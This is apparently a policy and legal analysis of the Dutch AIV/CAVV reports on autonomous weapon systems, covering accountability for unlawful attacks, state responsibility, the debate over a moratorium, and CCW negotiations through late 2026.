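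Bo has written an article on liability for failing to stop an unlawful attack, which the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces. This form of liability could suit weapons that a person supervises. It is of little use for autonomous weapons as the Dutch report defines them, because nobody can stop the attack once it is under way, so any case against the commander has to rest on the decision to launch.

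### Failures that nobody foresaw

In the fourth scenario, people program and deploy the weapon lawfully, but it attacks civilians because of a technical failure or a hack. The AIV and CAVV considered this no different in principle from the failure of any other weapon. They acknowledged that the risk grows as weapons become more complex and armed forces link more systems together, because nobody can then verify by calculation that the whole system will behave as expected. Deploying a weapon with a significant risk of failure may be reckless.

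The AIV/CAVV report does not say who answers for an unlawful attack if the risk was small and the commander had checked everything. On the report's premises, nobody has committed a crime in that case, except a hacker if there was one. The attack may not even have violated humanitarian law, which judges a commander on the information available at the time. The report's argument about the decision to deploy therefore does not cover a careful commander.

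Two international lawyers have debated whether this should be called a gap. According to Bo, Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that war already involves many accidents for which nobody is criminally liable, such as when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions or a soldier fires at a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. Heller considers an accountability gap a concern only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

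Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and because human and machine errors increasingly cause each other. She also suspects that militaries use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting system. She would rather rethink criminal law than accept its present limits.

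Heller is more convincing on whether the problem is new, and his position is close to the Dutch one. But an accountability gap that predates autonomous weapons is still a problem, and autonomy could widen it even if accidents become rarer. A soldier who shoots at a bus without looking properly may be reckless, and a court might punish him. If a sensor misidentifies the bus, the attack is a technical failure unless the commander was reckless in trusting the sensor.

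Bo wrote in May 2025 that no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

### The responsibility of states

A state is responsible for violations of humanitarian law by its armed forces, even if nobody proves that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. The AIV and CAVV saw no gap in state responsibility, and this is their strongest argument.

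The AIV and CAVV added that states have a duty of care before anyone launches the weapon. A state must buy autonomous weapons from reliable producers, test them adequately, and train commanders well enough to anticipate what the weapons will do. A state can be responsible for neglecting these duties.

The Lieber Institute article is less confident. It argues that when a weapon acts unpredictably and without specific human direction, its actions become difficult to attribute to the state. This seems to confuse attribution with whether the state broke a rule. The soldiers who launch the weapon belong to the state's armed forces, however unpredictably it behaves afterwards. Unpredictability makes it harder to establish a breach, but launching an unpredictable weapon may itself be a breach.

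#### The bombing of Mekele

To support their point about badly trained operators, the AIV and CAVV wrote that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the two countries' war of 1998–2000, had held Eritrea responsible for bombing Mekele airport because it used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. This description does not match the commission's 2004 award.

On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the airport at Mekele in Ethiopia. Two of the three aircraft that carried bombs dropped them on the neighbourhood around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said that 53 civilians died, 12 of them schoolchildren. The commission considered the airport a lawful target but held Eritrea liable for the harm in that neighbourhood.

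The commission also did not blame Eritrea simply for using inexperienced people. It accepted that Eritrea had few experienced people and had to use some without experience, and that the law requires only feasible precautions. The commission used the words "utterly inexperienced" when discussing how the error might have happened, and applied them to both the pilots and the people who programmed the aircraft's aiming computers. It found a lack of essential care because two of the three bombing runs had missed so badly. Eritrea had also done little to prevent a repetition and had withheld evidence, which the commission counted against it.

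The commission's actual decision supports the Dutch view of state responsibility better than the report's version of it does. The commission never established why the bombs fell where they did. It thought both computers might have contained the same wrong targeting data, and it did not believe that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, but it still held Eritrea liable. The decision is a useful precedent for state responsibility when nobody can fully explain a computer-aided attack, but it is little help in deciding whether an individual commander would be guilty of recklessness.

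#### Victims who sue

Ethiopia could bring its claim because it was a state and had a commission to hear it. Individual victims are not states, and they usually have no such commission. The AIV and CAVV noted that victims face questions about which court has jurisdiction, whether the state can claim immunity, and how to enforce a judgment in another country. They said this problem goes beyond autonomous weapons.

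Human Rights Watch used the United States to show how hard it would be for victims to sue successfully. The US military is immune from lawsuits over its combat activities in wartime and over acts in foreign countries. Manufacturers are immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead it. Even without these immunities, a victim would have to show that the weapon was defective, and a civilian death does not prove that. The Lieber Institute article adds that the system's design and training data may be classified.

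Autonomy did not create the problem, but it probably makes the evidence harder to obtain and understand. A scheme that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault would help with that. Human Rights Watch objected, correctly, that such a scheme would hold nobody to account, but it would leave victims better off than a lawsuit they cannot win.

### The government's position

The Dutch cabinet accepted the two bodies' reasoning on 4 March 2016, in Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2016). It agreed that existing law is enough to hold offenders accountable when people exercise meaningful control in the wider loop. It also stressed the need to train those responsible for deployment, as the armed forces already required for the Goalkeeper and the Patriot.

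The cabinet's condition is stricter than the one in the Dutch report's summary, which requires only that humans decide to deploy the weapon. The difference is important because a person can authorise an attack without making an informed decision. Bo cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, which is hardly enough for the informed judgement that meaningful human control requires.

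Parliament had also asked for a response to *Mind the Gap*, which Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert gave at the end of the same letter. They noted that Human Rights Watch counted weapons as fully autonomous if the human was out of the loop, or supervised them so little as to be effectively out of it. Using the Dutch definition instead, they argued that there was no accountability gap when there was meaningful control in the wider loop, and that the cabinet rejected fully autonomous weapons in any case.

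This reply largely avoids the argument. The ministers quoted a definition under which a weapon that nobody can stop after launch is fully autonomous, so the objection also covers weapons that the cabinet was prepared to use. Human Rights Watch mainly argued that the person who launches such a weapon will often lack the intent needed for a conviction, though it had confused matters by saying that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The ministers did not address the question of intent or mention Article 30.

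Socialist members of parliament pointed to American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan, where victims had hardly any way to obtain justice. In its answers of 30 May 2016 to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet said that liability for autonomous weapons under meaningful human control was no different from liability for any other weapon. This did not resolve the members' complaint that the existing system did not work for victims.

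D66 asked whether war crimes resulting from technical failures or programming errors required extra legal safeguards. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that no new rules were needed as long as there was meaningful human control, and that such control required extensive testing in a realistic environment. Testing should make such failures rarer, but the cabinet did not say who would answer for a failure that testing did not catch.

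## Why did the report reject a moratorium, and what has happened since?

In April 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, proposed a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. According to the AIV and CAVV, he wanted states to stop testing, making, trading and using them until they had agreed on an international framework. His report asked for national moratoria, which each state could declare on its own.

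### A pause or a ban

By April 2015 Heyns had refined his view. He told a CCW meeting that states could and should use autonomous weapons in armed conflict as long as they were "good tools" under meaningful human control. Without that control, he argued, states should not use them even if they would save lives, because human dignity requires a person to make life-and-death decisions. He also saw some promise in treating the programming of a weapon for a defined area and a limited time as a form of human control, which is close to the Dutch idea of the wider loop.

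The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots supported Heyns's proposed moratorium but preferred a permanent, pre-emptive ban. According to PAX, a co-founder, the ban would cover developing, producing and using weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The open letter of July 2015 also called for a ban, but only on offensive autonomous weapons, and warned against starting a military AI arms race. The ICRC was not calling for a ban or a moratorium at the time.

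A moratorium is easier to justify than a permanent ban, because its supporters only have to show that waiting is better than going ahead, not that the weapons will remain unacceptable. The AIV and CAVV discussed both in one chapter and often used the same arguments against each.

### Was a moratorium worth having?

The AIV and CAVV thought a moratorium was not expedient, for four reasons:

1. Autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a class, and existing law already governs their use.
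2. For at least ten years, people will decide whether to deploy them, so people can ensure that their use is lawful and can answer for it.
3. Weapons beyond human control are probably decades away.
4. Research should continue, because nobody can judge the legal and ethical issues without understanding the technology, which also has civilian uses.

Existing law is a good argument against a permanent ban, which would also rule out uses the two bodies considered lawful, such as attacks on warships at sea. It is a weaker argument against a pause. The two bodies wanted CCW states to agree quickly on what "autonomous weapon" and "meaningful human control" meant and to write a guide to interpreting the law, and Heyns wanted a pause to give states time for this kind of work.

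The forecasts about human control are a stronger argument against a pause. If weapons beyond human control are decades away, there is nothing to suspend yet, though a moratorium on them would also restrict armed forces very little. The forecasts do not cover weapons like the Harpy, which already existed and cannot be stopped after launch. Heyns's proposal appears to cover those too, since the two bodies said their definition of an autonomous weapon reflected his.

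The argument about research largely does not apply to Heyns's proposal, because his list of activities begins with testing and does not mention research. The confusion may have come from the ministers' request, which described his proposal as a moratorium on the *development* of *fully* autonomous weapons. The committee then defined that category far more narrowly than he had.

The two bodies also noted that weapons technology often advances in small steps, which makes it hard to decide what to forbid. Heyns had raised the same difficulty, but he concluded that states should review the technology early, before these steps led unnoticed to something dangerous.

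### Was it feasible?

The practical objections were stronger. Civilian companies develop much of the technology, and a weapon results from combining general-purpose software with particular hardware. While the software is in development, it is hard to tell how it will be used. This is a serious objection to any halt on development, temporary or permanent. It matters less for a moratorium on deployment, because armed forces know when they are deploying such a weapon.

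Members of parliament from GroenLinks, a green party, pointed out in 2016 that states had banned chemical weapons even though these also rely on civilian technology. The cabinet replied that chemical weapons are fairly simple, consist mainly of equipment and materials, and involve only a few industries. Autonomy depends on software, which is much harder to subject to export controls and is used in industries from car-making to finance. This is a good reason to expect export controls to fail, but it does not show that a ban on using the weapons would be pointless. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, although lasers have many civilian uses.

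There was also no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, which led the AIV and CAVV to ask, "a moratorium on what?" This is a bigger problem for a moratorium than for a ban, because negotiators can spend years defining what a treaty will prohibit, but a moratorium meant to give them that time needs a working definition from the start. Still, the committee had just written one, and a Dutch national moratorium could have used it.

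The committee compared the verification of a ban on autonomous weapons with that of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to develop them, states with them agree to reduce their arsenals, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors compliance. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or uranium, which inspectors can look for, whereas autonomous weapons can be built with programming languages that anyone can use. No clear line separates states that have the technology from those that do not. Inspectors would need access to civilian companies as well as military ones. The committee doubted that many states would accept this, and without such access states could not trust each other to comply.

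The comparison is a strong argument that nobody could verify a ban on possessing the technology. But Heyns had not proposed a non-proliferation regime, and states follow many rules of war without inspections. The committee itself relied on Article 36 reviews, which states carry out largely in private. Weak verification makes both temporary and permanent promises less valuable, though a state that suspects cheating can end a moratorium more easily than leave a treaty.

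Finally, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan had said at the April 2015 meeting that they would support a moratorium or a ban. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert put the CCW's membership at 121. With so little support, a treaty was unrealistic in the short term. But the lack of support from other states is a poor reason for a government to withhold its own, and it is not an argument against a national moratorium.

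### PAX's replies

PAX said the report left readers feeling that the committee was defining the problem away, and this criticism is largely fair. The committee reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons that would set their own objectives, which allowed it to reject something nobody was known to be building while accepting the weapons that worried the campaigners.

In April 2016, PAX's *Killer robots*, a reply to the government, asked who would set the limits on the weapons that remained. It asked whether a weapon could search a street, a city or a whole country, whether the search could last an hour or a month, and whether it could look for anyone in uniform or every man over 16. The committee's answer was that humanitarian law sets the limits case by case, which leaves each state to interpret them.

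PAX also argued that "when in doubt, you brake" (in translation). According to the open letter, such weapons were feasible within years rather than decades, and PAX found it strange that the committee set aside the judgement of so many AI researchers. It also thought the committee had focused too much on how the Netherlands might use these weapons. The report contained little about what would happen if they spread widely or were used against the Netherlands.

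The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that restrictions would probably have little effect and would harm civilian technology, and that discussing them would hamper the dialogue about human control. The claim about dialogue is speculative. But PAX's appeal to uncertainty supports a moratorium better than the permanent ban PAX wanted, because uncertainty is mainly a reason to wait.

PAX's third reply was that states had added treaties to existing law before, on chemical and biological weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The cabinet answered that states had banned weapons because of their effects, such as unnecessary suffering, not because people lacked control over them. The difference is real, because a blinding laser leaves distinctive injuries, while a strike by an autonomous weapon may look just like one that a person directed. But it does not show that existing law is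 enough, and as PAX's examples illustrate, states have often agreed new treaties on weapons that existing law already covered.

### The government's position in 2016

In March 2016 Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance, because such weapons could not comply with international law. They also rejected a moratorium as unfeasible and claimed that the ICRC agreed. The Dutch Red Cross then told the cabinet that the ICRC had said nothing about feasibility, and the cabinet reported this to the Tweede Kamer in May.

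In the same answers, the cabinet said a moratorium was undesirable for the next five years, though it might reconsider if developments in the technology or the international debate warranted it. It added that the Netherlands had no autonomous weapons, even by the committee's broad definition, and no plans to acquire any.

The Netherlands was therefore already doing much of what a national moratorium would have required, but had not committed to continuing. It had also rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance, which weakens one of the objections to a moratorium on them. If the cabinet knew what it was rejecting, it could have said what a moratorium should cover.

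### The 2021 update

In June 2020 the government requested an update. In it, *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment*, the AIV and CAVV still held that humanitarian law applies in full and that people must have meaningful control. They also still opposed a moratorium. By their count 30 countries now wanted one, but they thought this was too few. They repeated that stopping civilian technology would be very difficult and that states did not agree on which weapons a moratorium would cover.

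The main change was that the two bodies urged the government to seek an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons. They also wanted further regulation of other autonomous weapons, which they now called semi-autonomous. In 2015 they had seen no need for new legislation on meaningful human control, but now they suggested a protocol to the CCW or the Geneva Conventions that would set out what such control requires at each stage, from design to use. Possible criteria included the type of target, the length of the mission, the size of the area and the presence of civilians. They said operators should be able to monitor a weapon remotely and intervene, especially if it might kill. They also suggested making states liable for damage from technical failures even without fault, which would help victims when no individual is guilty.

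The law was the same as in 2015, but circumstances had changed. The United States, China and Russia were investing tens of billions of euros in new military technology, states trusted each other less, and armed groups were developing autonomous systems too. Without rules from states, private companies were likely to set the standards. For the same reasons, the two bodies advised the Netherlands to invest in semi-autonomous weapons so that its forces would not fall behind.

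The AIV and CAVV's support for a ban is hard to reconcile with their objections to a moratorium. Like a moratorium, a ban on development needs a definition, wide support and some way of dealing with civilian technology. The two bodies argued that a ban would only make explicit what humanitarian law already implies, since weapons outside human control cannot apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. That argument strengthens the legal case for a ban but does not make a ban easier to verify.

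It is also unclear which weapons the update proposes to ban. It adopts a five-level scale of autonomy, on which a fully autonomous weapon selects targets and attacks based on goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, "without further human involvement". The Harpy fits this description well, but the update lists it as semi-autonomous. The proposed ban could therefore be read as covering the Harpy, which is already in service, or only weapons that nobody has built.

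The Dutch government responded in June 2022 with its *Kabinetsreactie op het AIV/CAVV advies ‘Autonome wapensystemen’*. It doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would be effective, so it chose to keep working through the CCW. In July the Netherlands and six other European states proposed there that states outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons, which was close to what the two bodies had advised. During the 2022–23 parliamentary session, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that the CCW's expert group was a priority and that it saw opportunities there despite the difficult international situation.

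### Negotiations up to late 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia was among those that voted against. The resolution led to consultations in New York but created no binding rules.

The CCW's next chance to start treaty negotiations was its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In September, the expert group had adopted a report that the United States and Russia had weakened, according to Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Opinion had nevertheless moved far since 2015. Midway through the conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to a count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support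 a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how that proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". The text before delegates at about two o'clock on Saturday morning no longer specified whether the result would be binding. It still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions"; Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

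The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

Lack of support, the committee's clearest evidence in 2015, is therefore no longer the main obstacle, although the 98 states backed binding rules and not necessarily a moratorium or a ban. A few military powers now oppose an agreement, and the consensus rule allows them to block it. The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends, but it would not bind states that refused to join, which worried the Dutch government in 2022.

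The committee's alternative to a moratorium has not proved much more feasible. The committee wanted the CCW to agree as quickly as possible on what meaningful human control means, but the AIV and CAVV reported in their update that there was still no consensus.

### Are weapons beyond human control still decades away?

The AIV and CAVV made this forecast partly because they doubted that any state would want a fully autonomous weapon, and partly because of the limits of AI in 2015. Such a weapon would need advanced AI and the ability to learn, and experts estimated on average that human-level AI was several decades away. Computers still had difficulty understanding concepts and interpreting images and sounds.

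No public evidence shows that a state has fielded a weapon that sets its own military objectives and decides when to deploy itself, so the forecast has not failed. The AIV and CAVV still found in their update that existing weapons could learn only to a limited degree. They mentioned the Uran-9, a Russian unmanned tank that struggled in Syria when it was far from its operators.

But the technical reasons for the forecast no longer hold. General-purpose AI models now interpret images and speech, make plans and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A weapon that pursues a broad goal and picks its own targets and timing no longer looks a generation away, though building one that obeys the law would be far harder.

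So the forecast now depends mostly on states not wanting such weapons. The committee was probably right that few commanders would choose to give up control altogether. But it also warned that military and political leaders might not keep up with the speed of the battlefield, which would give states a reason to hand more decisions to machines.

The committee also foresaw that control could erode gradually, for example if computers take over command functions, and this now seems the more pressing danger. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, as saying that armed forces are already using AI in the targeting cycle, the wider loop in which the two bodies expected people to exercise control. If software proposes the targets, estimates the civilian harm and recommends the weapon, an officer can approve every step while exercising very little judgement. The weapon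 might still not count as fully autonomous as long as that officer formally decides on deployment, so the forecast could remain correct even though people had lost meaningful control.
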